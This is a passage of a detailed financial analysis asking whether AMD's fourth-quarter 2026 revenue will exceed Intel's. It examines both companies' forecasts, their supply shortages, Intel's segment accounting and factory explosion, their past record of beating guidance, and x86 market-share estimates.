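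Anthropic is harder to judge because AMD may invest $5 billion in it, more than three times AMD's expected lead over Intel. Anthropic had also depended heavily on outside investors and was preparing to go public when AMD reported. But most deliveries under its agreement with AMD are due in 2027 or later, so they can't have much effect on the fourth quarter.

The objection is much stronger for later years. AI developers plan to spend far more than before, and they depend on investors, lenders and sometimes suppliers for the money. If investors became less willing to provide it, AMD could lose sales while its own investments fell in value. An analyst asked Su on the call whether customers would have the financing and land for their 2027 plans. In the answer that Kovar quotes, Su said AMD had good visibility into land, power and data center buildings, but she didn't directly address financing.

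### Supply and the lower gross margin

Supply may limit AMD's sales this quarter more than demand. AMD's managers acknowledged on the call that demand exceeds supply, according to 东方财富网. The shortages involve several parts of an accelerator. TSMC makes the main chips on wafers. Other suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins these pieces on a substrate, a base that connects them to the rest of the system. AMD can't ship an accelerator if any one of these is missing.

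Wheatley reports that Su visited Taiwan in October to meet TSMC and other suppliers, and said afterwards that AMD would substantially increase its supply in the coming year. She also told analysts that AMD had secured the parts it needed. Most of the parts for fourth-quarter products must already have been in production when AMD gave its forecast, which fits with its large inventory at the end of September.

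Short supply reduces the risk that AMD will be left without buyers, because if one customer doesn't want its accelerators, another will probably take them. But it also makes it harder to recover from a production problem. If a supplier delivers memory three weeks late in December, AMD may have no other source, and some of its sales will move into 2027.

AMD expects its non-GAAP gross margin to fall from 56% in the third quarter to about 55% in the fourth, which implies a much lower margin on the additional sales. At 56%, AMD kept about $7.5 billion of its third-quarter revenue after the direct cost of its products. At 55%, it would keep about $9.4 billion of the forecast $17 billion. The additional $3.6 billion of revenue would therefore bring in about $1.9 billion of gross profit, or a little over 50 cents per dollar.

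One would expect a lower margin if much of the growth comes from racks, which contain memory and other parts that AMD has to buy. 东方财富网 also lists the rising cost of high-bandwidth memory among the pressures on AMD's profits. The lower margin doesn't affect whether AMD's revenue will exceed Intel's, but AMD earns less profit on each dollar of new sales than its existing business would suggest.

AMD still expects profit to grow quickly. It forecasts non-GAAP operating expenses of about $3.75 billion, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), compared with about $3.6 billion in the third quarter. If the gross margin is 55%, operating income would be about $5.6 billion, up 43% from the third quarter. Revenue would grow by only 27%, so AMD can accept a lower gross margin on Helios and still become more profitable overall.

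### What AMD expects in 2027

AMD expects revenue to keep growing after the fourth quarter. Su told analysts that total revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027, with server CPU revenue about doubling and the data center AI business growing even faster. Three months earlier, AMD had expected server CPU revenue to grow by more than 70%. Su attributed the higher forecast to customers' larger plans and AMD's success in obtaining more supply.

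If the fourth-quarter forecast is right, AMD's 2026 revenue will be about $52 billion, and growth of more than 80% would take it above $94 billion in 2027, an average of $23.5 billion a quarter. AMD also expects Data Center to supply more than 80% of the 2027 total, or at least $75 billion, up from about $33 billion in 2026. Its other businesses would bring in roughly $19 billion, about the same as in 2026, so almost all of the growth in 2027 would come from data centers, as in the fourth quarter.

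The analyst who asked about financing put AMD's planned data center deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts. If server CPUs account for about half of Data Center revenue in 2026 and their sales double the next year, they will bring in about $33 billion in 2027. That leaves around $42 billion of Data Center revenue for accelerators and racks, or roughly $14 billion per gigawatt. The true figure could easily be a few billion dollars higher or lower, since AMD may record the revenue in a different year from the deployment.

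At $14 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 2 gigawatts would be worth about $28 billion, more than five times the most AMD could invest in the company. OpenAI and Meta would spend about $170 billion on 12 gigawatts, but the shares they could earn through their warrants were worth $155 billion on November 3. AMD's shares were much cheaper when it signed the agreements, so it probably intended to offer a much smaller discount.

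AMD needs between $6.1 billion and $7.9 billion in accelerator revenue in the fourth quarter if server CPU revenue doesn't fall. By the same estimate, that would correspond to about half a gigawatt, and some of the revenue will come from older products. AMD has agreements for up to 14 gigawatts, so it seems to have more than enough potential demand for one quarter. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how many racks AMD and its manufacturers can finish, deliver and get customers to accept by December 26.

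## Intel's third-quarter accounts and its lower forecast

AMD's expected lead also depends on a fall in Intel's revenue. On October 29, 2026, Intel reported third-quarter revenue of $16.51 billion, 21% more than a year earlier, and its data center sales grew faster than they had in 15 years. But it forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, the midpoint of which is about 6% below third-quarter revenue. Intel still gets about half its revenue from PCs, and PC makers are cutting their orders.

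### Why Intel's segments add up to more than its revenue

Intel's Data Center and AI segment, which sells Xeon processors, had third-quarter revenue of $7.3 billion, up 78% from a year earlier. Client Computing and Physical AI, which sells mainly PC processors, had revenue of $8.1 billion, down 5%. Intel Foundry had revenue of $6.7 billion, up 58%. The three figures add up to $22.1 billion, far more than Intel's total revenue, because the foundry figure includes sales to other parts of Intel, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026).

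Suppose the foundry makes a processor and charges Intel's PC group $60 for it, and the PC group sells it to a laptop maker for $100. The foundry records $60 of revenue and the PC group records $100, but Intel has received only $100 from outside the company. When Intel combines its segments into one set of accounts, a step called consolidation, it subtracts the $60. This doesn't change its total profit, because it also subtracts the PC group's $60 cost.

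Intel subtracted $6.3 billion in this way in the third quarter, as Blackwood (2026) reports in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*. That fits with *英特尔：PC先塌，代工仍“稍后再说”*, by 研外之意 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, which puts the foundry's revenue from outside customers at only $411 million. The table is in billions of dollars. The figure for other businesses is what remains after the other figures are subtracted, and total operating income is the GAAP figure, which also deducts costs that Intel doesn't assign to a segment.

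| | Revenue | Change on the year | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client Computing and Physical AI | 8.1 | −5% | 2.3 |
| Data Center and AI | 7.3 | +78% | 3.0 |
| Intel Foundry | 6.7 | +58% | −1.9 |
| Other businesses | 0.7 | – | – |
| Sales between segments | −6.3 | – | – |
| Total | 16.5 | +21% | 2.5 |

The foundry grew 58%, but about 94% of its revenue came from Intel itself. Outside revenue rose by $118 million from the second quarter, mostly because of a one-time customer project. 杨, in *英特暴跌！Q4指引远逊预期，内存涨价冲击PC需求、数据中心芯片供应受限*, misreads the growth as a sign that Intel is winning manufacturing orders from other companies.

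The foundry's losses also make Intel's other segments hard to compare with AMD's. Intel's Data Center and AI segment had an operating margin of 42%, compared with 34% for AMD's Data Center segment. But AMD pays TSMC prices that include TSMC's profit, while Intel's product groups buy from a foundry that loses money. If the foundry charged them enough to cover its costs, they would earn less. Intel as a whole had operating income of about $2.5 billion under GAAP and $3.2 billion on a non-GAAP basis. AMD's was higher on both measures, at $2.8 billion and $3.9 billion, although its revenue was $3.1 billion lower.

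Intel's GAAP net income fell by 18%, from $4.06 billion to $3.32 billion, even though its business became more profitable. A year earlier, its operating margin was 5%, or about $0.7 billion of operating income, so most of its net income must have come from gains outside its ordinary business. Intel had just completed the sale of a majority stake in Altera, a maker of programmable chips (Intel, 2025), and the sale probably contributed to those gains. Non-GAAP net income, which rose by 169% to $2.8 billion, is a better measure of the business's performance in this case.

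### The fourth-quarter forecast

Intel expects its revenue, gross margin and earnings per share to be lower in the fourth quarter than in the third. The table compares this forecast with earlier results, including the second-quarter margins that Intel published in July.

| | Q4 2026 (forecast) | Q3 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $15.0–16.0 billion | $16.5 billion | $16.1 billion | $13.7 billion |
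| GAAP gross margin | 37.1% | 43.0% | 40.4% | 38.2% |
| Non-GAAP gross margin | 38.0% | 44.1% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| GAAP earnings per share | $0.10 | $0.60 | −$2.16 | $0.90 |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | $0.25 | $0.52 | $0.42 | $0.23 |

Intel's revenue would still be well above the $12.8 billion to $13.8 billion it forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025. Its non-GAAP gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of its products, was about $7.3 billion in the third quarter. At the midpoint of Intel's forecast, gross profit would fall by $1.4 billion to $5.9 billion, while revenue would fall by only $1.0 billion. Intel's factory running costs don't fall in proportion to its sales.

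Intel also sold about $23 billion of new shares in August, which lowers its earnings per share. It expects to have roughly 5.4 billion shares in the fourth quarter. At 25 cents a share, its non-GAAP net income would be about $1.4 billion, half of what it earned in the third quarter.

### How much of the fall comes from PCs

Intel expects its client (PC) revenue to fall by more than its total revenue. The company forecasts a drop in client revenue of more than 20% from the third quarter, according to *英特尔盘后大跌23%，第四季度业绩指引低于预期* (李, 2026). A 20% drop from the third quarter's $8.1 billion would be $1.6 billion, while total revenue would fall by $1.0 billion at the midpoint of the forecast.

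The rest of Intel therefore has to grow by about $0.6 billion. If all of it comes from Data Center and AI, the segment's revenue will rise by about 8%, to $7.9 billion, compared with a 17% rise in the third quarter. Intel's data center business should keep growing, but too slowly to make up for the decline in PCs, and the company attributes that to limited supply.

On the earnings call, an analyst asked why Intel's forecast was about $1.8 billion below what analysts had expected. David Zinsner, the chief financial officer, attributed about $300 million of the gap to the explosion at the Kiryat Gat plant and most of the rest to PCs, according to 研外之意. His breakdown doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall from the third quarter. Without the explosion, the midpoint of Intel's forecast would presumably have been $15.8 billion. The reports of the call give no similar figure for the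 Xeon sales that Intel is losing to its other supply problems.

If Intel expected its client revenue to stay at the third-quarter level, the midpoint of its forecast would be about $17.1 billion, slightly above AMD's $17.0 billion. AMD's expected lead therefore depends on the PC downturn as well as its own accelerators. The explosion matters much less, since adding $300 million back to Intel's forecast would still leave AMD $1.2 billion ahead. AMD also sells PC processors, but they brought in only 22% of its third-quarter revenue, while Intel's client segment brought in 49% of Intel's.

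### Why PC makers are buying fewer processors

The downturn comes mainly from the price of memory. AI data centers need so much of it that manufacturers such as Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can charge far more, which makes laptops and desktops more expensive. Data center operators will pay the higher prices but many PC buyers won't, so the AI boom is raising Intel's server sales while reducing its PC sales.

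Intel's chief executive, Tan, said customers had begun to signal a slowdown in recent weeks and that the correction had sped up over two months (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). PC makers are also using up processors they already have, so Intel's sales can fall faster than PC sales.

For example, a company that makes 100,000 PCs a month and keeps two months' supply of processors normally buys 300,000 processors a quarter. If its sales fall by 10%, it needs 270,000 for the quarter but 20,000 fewer in stock, so it buys only 250,000, a fall of 17%. Once its stock reaches the new level, its purchases recover to 270,000 a quarter, even if PC sales don't improve. Intel expects PC makers to keep reducing their stock until at least the first quarter of 2027, so some of the fall in its client revenue should be temporary.

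AMD gave much the same account of the PC market five days later and limited its own shipments for that reason, which makes Intel's explanation more credible. The market may not explain everything, though, because Intel's client revenue fell by 9% from the second quarter to the third, while AMD's fell by 4%. Intel's revenue from "AI PCs", which have processors with extra circuits for running AI models, rose by 35% from a year earlier, but this didn't offset the decline in its other PC products.

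### The shortage of Xeon processors

Intel's data center results help explain why AMD's server CPU sales doubled. Intel's data center revenue also grew, by about $3.2 billion in a year, even though the company couldn't make enough Xeons. This is good evidence that customers need more server CPUs in general, but it doesn't show how much of the demand comes from AI agents and how much from the need for CPUs to run alongside accelerators. The segment also sells custom chips, whose revenue more than doubled, so Xeon sales may have grown somewhat more slowly than the segment as a whole.

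AMD probably still gained market share from Intel in server CPUs, because its sales grew faster and some customers may have turned to AMD during Intel's shortage. When an analyst on Intel's call mentioned AMD's faster expected growth in servers, Intel answered that its market share would depend on how quickly supply improved.

Tan blamed the shortage partly on manufacturing. Intel makes Granite Rapids, one of its newest Xeons, with a process called Intel 3. To get more processors from the same machines, it wants to raise the yield (the share of chips that work) and shorten the time each wafer takes. Tan said he was "demanding significant execution from the team". In the third quarter, yields rose and Intel made more Intel 3 wafers than it expected.

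Even with more wafers, Intel would be limited by an industry-wide shortage of the advanced substrates on which it assembles its newest Xeons. These processors consist of several chips, which Intel connects with small silicon bridges inside the substrate, a technique called EMIB. Without the right substrate, Intel can't assemble finished chips into a processor.

This also limits how far Intel can use spare PC capacity to make Xeons. A factory can't quickly switch from one process to another. Intel does use its newest process, 18A, for both laptop processors and a new Xeon called Clearwater Forest, so weaker PC sales might free some capacity there. But Clearwater Forest needs EMIB, which requires the scarce substrates.

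The explosion added to the shortage. It killed two workers and seriously injured a third in mid-October at the Kiryat Gat plant, known as Fab 28, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown, to cost $600 million*. Intel closed the plant, which makes server processors with the company's older 10-nanometer technology, for about two weeks and expected to restart production around the end of October. Because chips take months to make, the interruption should also reduce revenue in the first quarter of 2027, by roughly another $300 million.

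Intel expects the accident to lower its fourth-quarter gross margin by about 2 percentage points. At the midpoint of the forecast, that implies roughly $400 million less gross profit on $300 million of lost sales, because Intel also has to pay for the idle plant and discard damaged wafers. These are early estimates. 박 (2026) reports in *인텔, 실적 선방에도 시간외 23% 급락…공장사고·PC 부진에 발목* that Intel was still checking which unfinished wafers it could use when Zinsner spoke to Reuters.

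An executive at a US company that builds systems with Intel's chips told Martin that he hadn't seen a shortage on the scale Intel described. He suspected that server makers such as Dell had reserved enough processors for ordinary businesses, while the largest cloud companies would take everything Intel could supply. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that the unmet demand comes mainly from the customers spending most on AI.

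### What Intel expects in 2027

Intel expects the PC slowdown to last through at least the first half of 2027. It forecasts that worldwide PC shipments will fall by about 10% in 2027, close to AMD's forecast of at least 10%. 李 reports that Zinsner expects no lasting recovery until memory becomes easier to get and prices return to normal. Tan expects memory prices to be a serious problem for the whole market in 2027.

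In servers, by contrast, Intel expects the industry to ship over 30% more CPUs in both 2026 and 2027, and thinks the shortage could continue into 2028. If the market grows at that rate, AMD can't double its server CPU revenue in 2027 just by growing with it. AMD would also need to take share from competitors, raise its prices or sell more expensive processors. Intel's supply problems would help AMD do this, provided AMD can get enough chips from TSMC.

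To catch up, Intel expects to make capital investments of about $20 billion in 2026 and much more in 2027, when it will be expanding production on Intel 3 and 18A and preparing to start production on its next process, 14A, in 2028. Zinsner called 2027 an investment year and said free cash flow probably wouldn't be positive. Intel can afford this for a while, since it had about $54 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against roughly $50 billion of debt. But the new capacity will come too late to affect the fourth quarter of 2026.

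Outside foundry customers are unlikely to change Intel's revenue comparison with AMD soon. Even if the foundry's outside revenue doubled from one quarter to the next, Intel would gain only about $400 million. A Bank of America analyst asked when these customers would move from evaluating Intel's technology to ordering chips. Tan declined to discuss individual customers but said some packaging customers might be ready to announce agreements within two quarters.

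Intel doesn't seem to have changed its fourth-quarter forecast since October 29. On November 18, Intel (2026) announced a closer collaboration with Microsoft on the Azure cloud service, covering Xeon processors and advanced packaging. The agreement could increase demand for Xeons, but Intel already has more orders for them than it can fill this quarter.

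## The two forecasts compared, and how past forecasts turned out

AMD would outsell Intel at any pair of results within the two companies' forecast ranges, but over the past six quarters both companies' revenue usually exceeded the top of their range. Twice in 2026, Intel beat the midpoint of its forecast by more than it now needs to match AMD's $17 billion forecast. AMD is still more likely to come out ahead because it has also beaten its own forecast every time, but its lead could easily be much smaller than $1.5 billion.

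### The arithmetic of the two ranges

AMD's forecast has a margin of plus or minus 3%, or $510 million, and Intel's has a range of plus or minus $500 million. The table is in billions of dollars.

| | Bottom of range | Midpoint | Top of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 16.49 | 17.00 | 17.51 |
| Intel | 15.00 | 15.50 | 16.00 |
| AMD's lead | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.51 |

AMD's lead would be $0.49 billion if its revenue came in at the bottom of its range and Intel's at the top, and $2.51 billion in the reverse case. The ranges are almost equally wide, so the lead is about $1.5 billion at their bottoms, midpoints or tops. If each company's revenue exceeds its forecast by the same amount, the lead doesn't change.

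If AMD's revenue is exactly $17 billion, Intel has to beat its midpoint by 9.7% to match AMD. If Intel's revenue is exactly $15.5 billion, AMD has to miss its forecast by 8.8% for the two to be equal. The percentages differ only because Intel's forecast is smaller. If Intel beat its midpoint and AMD missed its own, errors of 4.6% each would be enough, and both would have revenue of about $16.2 billion.

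Neither company says how likely its revenue is to fall within its range. AMD used a margin of $300 million for each of the previous four quarters, and as its forecasts grew, that margin shrank from 3.1% of the forecast to 2.3%. The new 3% margin may mean that AMD is less sure of this quarter, or only that $300 million had become too narrow for a company of its size.

### Six quarters of forecasts

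The next table compares each company's revenue with the midpoint of its earlier guidance, in billions of dollars. The surprise is the difference as a percentage of the midpoint. The figures are from the companies' quarterly releases, except the latest AMD and Intel results, which are from the accounts described above.

| | AMD forecast | AMD revenue | Surprise | Intel forecast | Intel revenue | Surprise |
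|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 7.4 | 7.69 | +3.9% | 11.8 | 12.86 | +9.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 8.7 | 9.25 | +6.3% | 13.1 | 13.65 | +4.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 9.6 | 10.27 | +7.0% | 13.3 | 13.67 | +2.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 9.8 | 10.25 | +4.6% | 12.2 | 13.6 | about +11% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.2 | 11.54 | +3.0% | 14.3 | 16.13 | +12.8% |
| Q3 2026 | 13.0 | 13.38 | +2.9% | 16.3 | 16.51 | +1.3% |
| Average | | | +4.6% | | | +7% |

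All twelve results were above the midpoint, and nine were above the top of the range, five of them AMD's and four Intel's. If the results were independent and each was equally likely to be above or below the midpoint, all twelve would be above it about once in 4,000 attempts. But the quarters weren't independent. Demand for data center chips grew very quickly in this period and could have repeatedly pushed both companies' revenue above their forecasts. The gap between the two current ranges is weak evidence by itself, because only three of the twelve past results fell within the forecast range.

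AMD's surprises have been smaller and more regular than Intel's. They have also shrunk since the fourth quarter of 2025, when revenue beat the forecast by 7%. That quarter included about $390 million from MI308 accelerators sold to China, which the forecast had left out. Without those sales, the surprise would have been 2.9%, the same as in the latest quarter. AMD tends to beat its forecast by about 3% to 6%, which would put revenue for the fourth quarter of 2026 roughly between $17.5 billion and $18 billion.

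Intel beat its forecasts by between 1.3% and 12.8%, so the 7% average is a poor prediction for any one quarter. But the company does beat its forecasts reliably. According to MarketBeat, Tan called the first quarter of 2026 Intel's sixth in a row of "exceeding financial expectations", and the two quarters since would make eight.

### Why companies forecast less than they expect

Executives usually have more to lose from a forecast that is too high than from one that is too low. Beating guidance earns a company favorable headlines, but after a miss it has to explain the shortfall to shareholders, who may sell and sometimes sue.

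Accounting research supports the idea that companies set targets they can beat, although most of it concerns earnings per share rather than revenue. Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki (2006), in *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets*, studied guidance from US companies between 1995 and 2001. Companies were more likely to issue guidance when analysts were initially too optimistic. Analysts then revised their estimates quickly, and their final estimates were more likely to be ones the company could meet or beat.

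Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker examined earnings ranges that companies published between 1996 and 2010 in *Does the Midpoint of Range Earnings Forecasts Represent Managers' Expectations?* (2014). They concluded that managers' real expectations were usually near the top of the range. If that also holds for revenue, AMD's managers expect about $17.5 billion and Intel's about $16 billion, and the expected lead is still $1.5 billion.

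Earnings forecasts are easier to beat than revenue forecasts, because a company can also raise earnings by cutting costs. Intel forecast non-GAAP earnings of zero for the first quarter of 2026 and reported 29 cents a share. It forecast 20 cents for the second quarter and reported 42 cents. In the third quarter it earned 52 cents against a forecast of 38, according to AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings* (2026). Earnings that quarter were 37% above the forecast, while revenue was only 1.3% above the midpoint of its forecast range. Studies of earnings guidance may therefore overstate how conservative a company's revenue forecasts are.

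Forecasting too little can also hurt a company, because investors react to the forecast as well as to the result. Intel's midpoint was well over $1 billion below what analysts had expected, and Intel seems to have little reason to disappoint them that badly just to beat its forecast three months later. The forecast is likely somewhat cautious, but it is probably not $1.5 billion too low.

### How Intel could still finish ahead

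Intel could still have higher revenue than AMD. It needs to beat the midpoint of its forecast by 9.7% to reach $17 billion, and it beat its midpoint by more than that in both the first and second quarters of 2026. Intel (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $13.6 billion, $1.4 billion above its midpoint, and second-quarter revenue was $1.8 billion above its midpoint.

If Intel repeated its best surprise, 12.8%, its fourth-quarter revenue would be $17.48 billion, and AMD would need to beat its own forecast by 2.8% to draw level. AMD's smallest surprise in the table, 2.9%, would give it $17.49 billion, only about $12 million more than Intel.

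By one calculation, AMD would lead in all 36 pairings of one of its six past surprises with one of Intel's. But the result of the closest pairing changes if the surprises are measured in dollars. Intel's best surprise was $1.83 billion and AMD's smallest was $285 million, and adding those to the midpoints of the two forecasts would put Intel ahead by about $40 million.

The grid gives AMD's lead in billions of dollars for several combinations. A minus sign means that Intel would have more revenue.

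| | Intel meets its midpoint (15.5) | Intel repeats its average surprise (16.6) | Intel repeats its best surprise (17.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD repeats its smallest surprise (17.5) | +2.0 | +0.9 | level |
| AMD meets its forecast (17.0) | +1.5 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| AMD is at the bottom of its range (16.5) | +1.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| AMD misses its forecast by 10% (15.3) | −0.2 | −1.3 | −2.2 |

The middle column is the most interesting because it assumes only that Intel beats its midpoint by 7%, its average. AMD would then lose the lead by falling just 2.5% short of its own midpoint, which is still within its forecast range. AMD hasn't missed a forecast in this period, so this isn't the most likely outcome. But it is much more plausible than the 8.8% shortfall it would take for AMD to lose the lead if Intel only hit its midpoint.

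### Whether Intel can repeat its surprises

Intel has forecast a fall in revenue from the previous quarter three times since the spring of 2025, and each time its revenue stayed roughly level. In the clearest case, the first quarter of 2026, Intel expected a drop of about 11%, from $13.7 billion to $12.2 billion, but its revenue was $13.6 billion. If the decline forecast for the fourth quarter doesn't happen either, Intel's revenue will be about $16.5 billion. AMD would still lead by about half a billion dollars if it met its forecast, and would have to fall 2.9% short of it to lose the lead.

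Intel's two largest surprises came from making more chips than it had expected. When it reported its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Intel predicted that supply would be at its lowest in the first quarter, but supply turned out better than that. Tan credited "disciplined execution to expand available supply" in Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026), and Zinsner also mentioned price changes and a better mix of products, according to MarketBeat. Zinsner said that Intel benefited from higher factory yields and shorter production times in the second quarter.

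Extra production turns into revenue only when customers are waiting for it. In early 2026 they were waiting across most of Intel's business, and they still are for Xeon processors, but PC makers are now cutting their processor orders. If a factory makes 5% more laptop chips than planned this quarter, many of the extra chips will probably end up in Intel's inventory.

That leaves servers and PCs as the two possible sources of another $1.5 billion for Intel. If all of it came from servers, Data Center and AI revenue would have to reach about $9.4 billion, 29% more than in the third quarter. The segment grew by 17% in the third quarter, and the shortage of substrates makes a sudden acceleration unlikely. If all of it came from PCs, client revenue would have to stay near $8 billion, but Intel expects it to fall by more than 20% from $8.1 billion. A mix of the two is more plausible, but Intel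 would still have to be badly wrong about both markets.

Better production may not raise Intel's revenue by much. In the third quarter, Intel made more Intel 3 wafers than planned, yet its total revenue was only $0.2 billion above the midpoint of its forecast.

Timing should also make Intel's forecast slightly more accurate. Intel gave its second-quarter forecast on April 23, less than four weeks into the quarter. It gave its fourth-quarter forecast on October 29, a week further into the quarter and after the slowdown in PC orders and the explosion at Kiryat Gat had begun to affect its plans. A surprise of 10% or more therefore seems unlikely this time, but after two in three quarters, it can't be ruled out.

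### Why AMD's record may not apply to Helios

AMD's record comes from forecasts that were easier to meet. The largest quarterly revenue increase it forecast in the previous six quarters was about 13%, and it now expects 27%. In dollars, it forecast an increase of about $1.5 billion for the third quarter and $3.6 billion for the fourth.

Much of AMD's record of beating its guidance also comes from established products. AMD had predicted 80% growth in third-quarter server CPU revenue, and that revenue doubled. If it reached around $4.3 billion, the extra growth was worth roughly $0.4 billion, about as much as the total by which AMD beat its forecast. The rest of the company, including accelerators, must then have come in close to forecast overall. The record is therefore good evidence about EPYC, but much weaker evidence about a rack that AMD has only just begun to ship in volume.

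Rack sales make revenue less predictable from quarter to quarter. AMD sells processors to many customers, so if one order is late, another may be early. But Helios racks have only a handful of very large buyers, so one late order can push a lot of revenue into a later quarter.

A short delay could remove AMD's lead. The company needs at least $6.1 billion of accelerator revenue in the fourth quarter, or about $470 million a week if it spreads deliveries evenly. At that rate, the $1.5 billion between the two midpoints is a little more than three weeks of accelerator revenue. But deliveries of a new product tend to increase through the quarter, so the last three weeks are probably worth more than the first three, and a two-week delay in December might be enough. This assumes that the delay affects all of AMD's accelerators. AMD would lose less revenue from a problem confined to Helios or to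 one customer's racks.

Short supply could also limit how far AMD beats its forecast, although the company has a large inventory to draw on. AMD beat its last two forecasts by about 3% each while supply was tightening, and beating this one by as much would keep it ahead of Intel in nearly every case in the grid.

Both companies have become more specific about shortages in the risk lists that accompany their forecasts. In February, AMD warned in general terms about the availability of materials and substrates, and by May it had added "components (such as memory supply)". Intel wrote in July of "current industry-wide substrate and memory shortages". Lawyers write these lists to protect the companies if a forecast fails and include almost everything that could go wrong, so a new item is only weak evidence that the problem is likely.

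Investors may get no warning before the results if AMD is going to lose its lead. In its August release, AMD said it had no intention or obligation to update its outlook unless the law requires it. Companies that expect a large miss often warn investors anyway, but AMD could lose its lead with revenue of $16.5 billion, which is within its forecast range, and Intel could take the lead without missing its own forecast.

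## Which company sells more of each kind of chip

AMD could earn more revenue than Intel in the fourth quarter while selling far fewer processors. Intel ships about two-thirds of all x86 processors and leads in servers, desktops and laptops. AMD earned more data center revenue than Intel in the third quarter, but only because it also sells AI accelerators.

### Revenue by product line

The table compares the companies' third-quarter revenue in billions of dollars, using Blackwood's figures. A dash means the company doesn't report that line. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

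| | AMD | Intel | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 8.5 | 7.3 | +1.2 |
| PC chips | 2.9 | 8.1 | −5.2 |
| Gaming | 0.8 | – | +0.8 |
| Embedded | 1.1 | – | +1.1 |
| Chip manufacturing for outside customers | – | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Other businesses | – | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Total | 13.4 | 16.5 | −3.1 |

AMD's and Intel's segments don't match exactly. AMD's Data Center segment combines EPYC and Instinct, while Intel's contains Xeon processors, custom chips and processors for networking and storage equipment. AMD also sells processors for that equipment but counts them in its Embedded segment, according to *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026). Intel's PC segment is also broader than AMD's. In early 2025, Intel divided its Network and Edge Group between its PC and data center segments, according to a company release reproduced by the German site Hartware. Edge chips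 go into machines outside data centers, such as factory equipment, and AMD counts its nearest equivalents in Embedded.

These differences don't change which company leads. If all of AMD's Embedded revenue were counted in Data Center, AMD's lead there would grow from $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. Intel's PC chip revenue is nearly three times AMD's, a gap too large to be due to a few edge products.

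By the rough breakdown above, accelerators brought in at most $4.3 billion of AMD's Data Center revenue in the third quarter. Intel's accelerator, the GPU D-Series, isn't out yet. Without accelerators, AMD's data center revenue could have been as low as $4.3 billion, well below Intel's $7.3 billion.

### How research firms count processors

Neither AMD nor Intel publishes the number of processors it ships, so research firms estimate it. One way is to divide a company's revenue from a product by the product's average price. If a company has $4 billion of revenue from laptop chips that sell for $100 on average, it has shipped about 40 million, but if the average is actually $110, it has shipped only about 36 million. Firms can check such estimates against information from PC makers, suppliers and the chip companies themselves.

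Two firms' counts for the third quarter of 2026 agree closely on AMD's share of server processors. Mercury Research put it at 35.5% (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*), and Jon Peddie Research put it at 34.1% (Peddie, 2026, *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined*). The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both firms can draw on the same company accounts.

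Mercury also estimates desktop and laptop shares. AMD's desktop share fell to 29.9%, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel 5,1 százalékpontot nyert az asztali processzorok piacán* (2026). Its laptop share was a record, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*, so it must have been above the second quarter's 28.9%. The year-earlier shares are from HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share* and Tom's Hardware's *AMD continues to chip away at Intel's x86 market share*.

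Revenue shares are available only for earlier quarters. The table's server and overall figures come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*, and the desktop figure comes from heise's *Processors*.

| | AMD's units, Q3 2026 | Intel's units, Q3 2026 | Change in AMD's unit share on the year | AMD's revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 35.5% | 64.5% | +7.7 points | 46.2% (Q1 2026) |
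| Desktops | 29.9% | 70.1% | −3.7 points | 42.6% (Q4 2025) |
| Laptops | above 28.9% | below 71.1% | at least +7.0 points | – |
| All x86 | 33.9% | 66.1% | +3.0 points | 38.1% (Q1 2026) |

The unit shares for all x86 processors include chips for game consoles and embedded devices. Intel has no big console business, so including these chips raises AMD's share. In the second quarter, AMD had 34.1% of the market with them and 30.7% without them.

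Intel's overall share rose 0.2 points from the second quarter, its first such gain since 2025. Intel never lost the top spot, although *Intel claims CPU top spot for the first time* (Amir, 2026) makes the gain sound like a change of leader.

These shares leave out processors that use Arm, a rival instruction set. Apple uses Arm chips in its Macs, Amazon designs its own for its data centers, and Nvidia sells one called Vera. If a cloud company replaces Intel servers with Arm servers, AMD's share of x86 rises even if AMD sells no more chips than before. The shares are therefore good for comparing AMD with Intel, but of little use for judging how either is doing in the whole processor market.

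### Why a revenue share can exceed a unit share

A company that sells more expensive chips than its rival has a larger share of revenue than of units. Suppose AMD sells 35 server processors for $1,700 each and Intel sells 65 for $1,000 each. AMD has 35% of the units but 48% of the revenue, with $59,500 to Intel's $65,000.

In the first quarter of 2026, AMD had 33.2% of server processor unit sales and 46.2% of the revenue, so its average price was about 73% higher than Intel's. In desktop processors, AMD had 36.4% of unit sales and 42.6% of revenue at the end of 2025, so its average price was about 30% higher.

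AMD doesn't necessarily charge 73% more than Intel for a comparable server processor, because much of the difference in average price may come from which processors Mercury counts. Intel's average includes its networking and storage processors, which are probably cheaper than its main Xeons. If Mercury had counted only the two companies' main server processors, AMD's unit share in that quarter would have been 43.5% instead of 33.2%, and its average price would have been at least 12% higher than Intel's.

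The revenue shares are also less independent than the unit shares. According to heise, AMD used Mercury's figures to estimate its own share of server revenue at the end of 2025. AMD knows its own revenue exactly but relies on outside estimates for Intel's, and it has a reason to publish a flattering number.

### Which company sells more server CPUs

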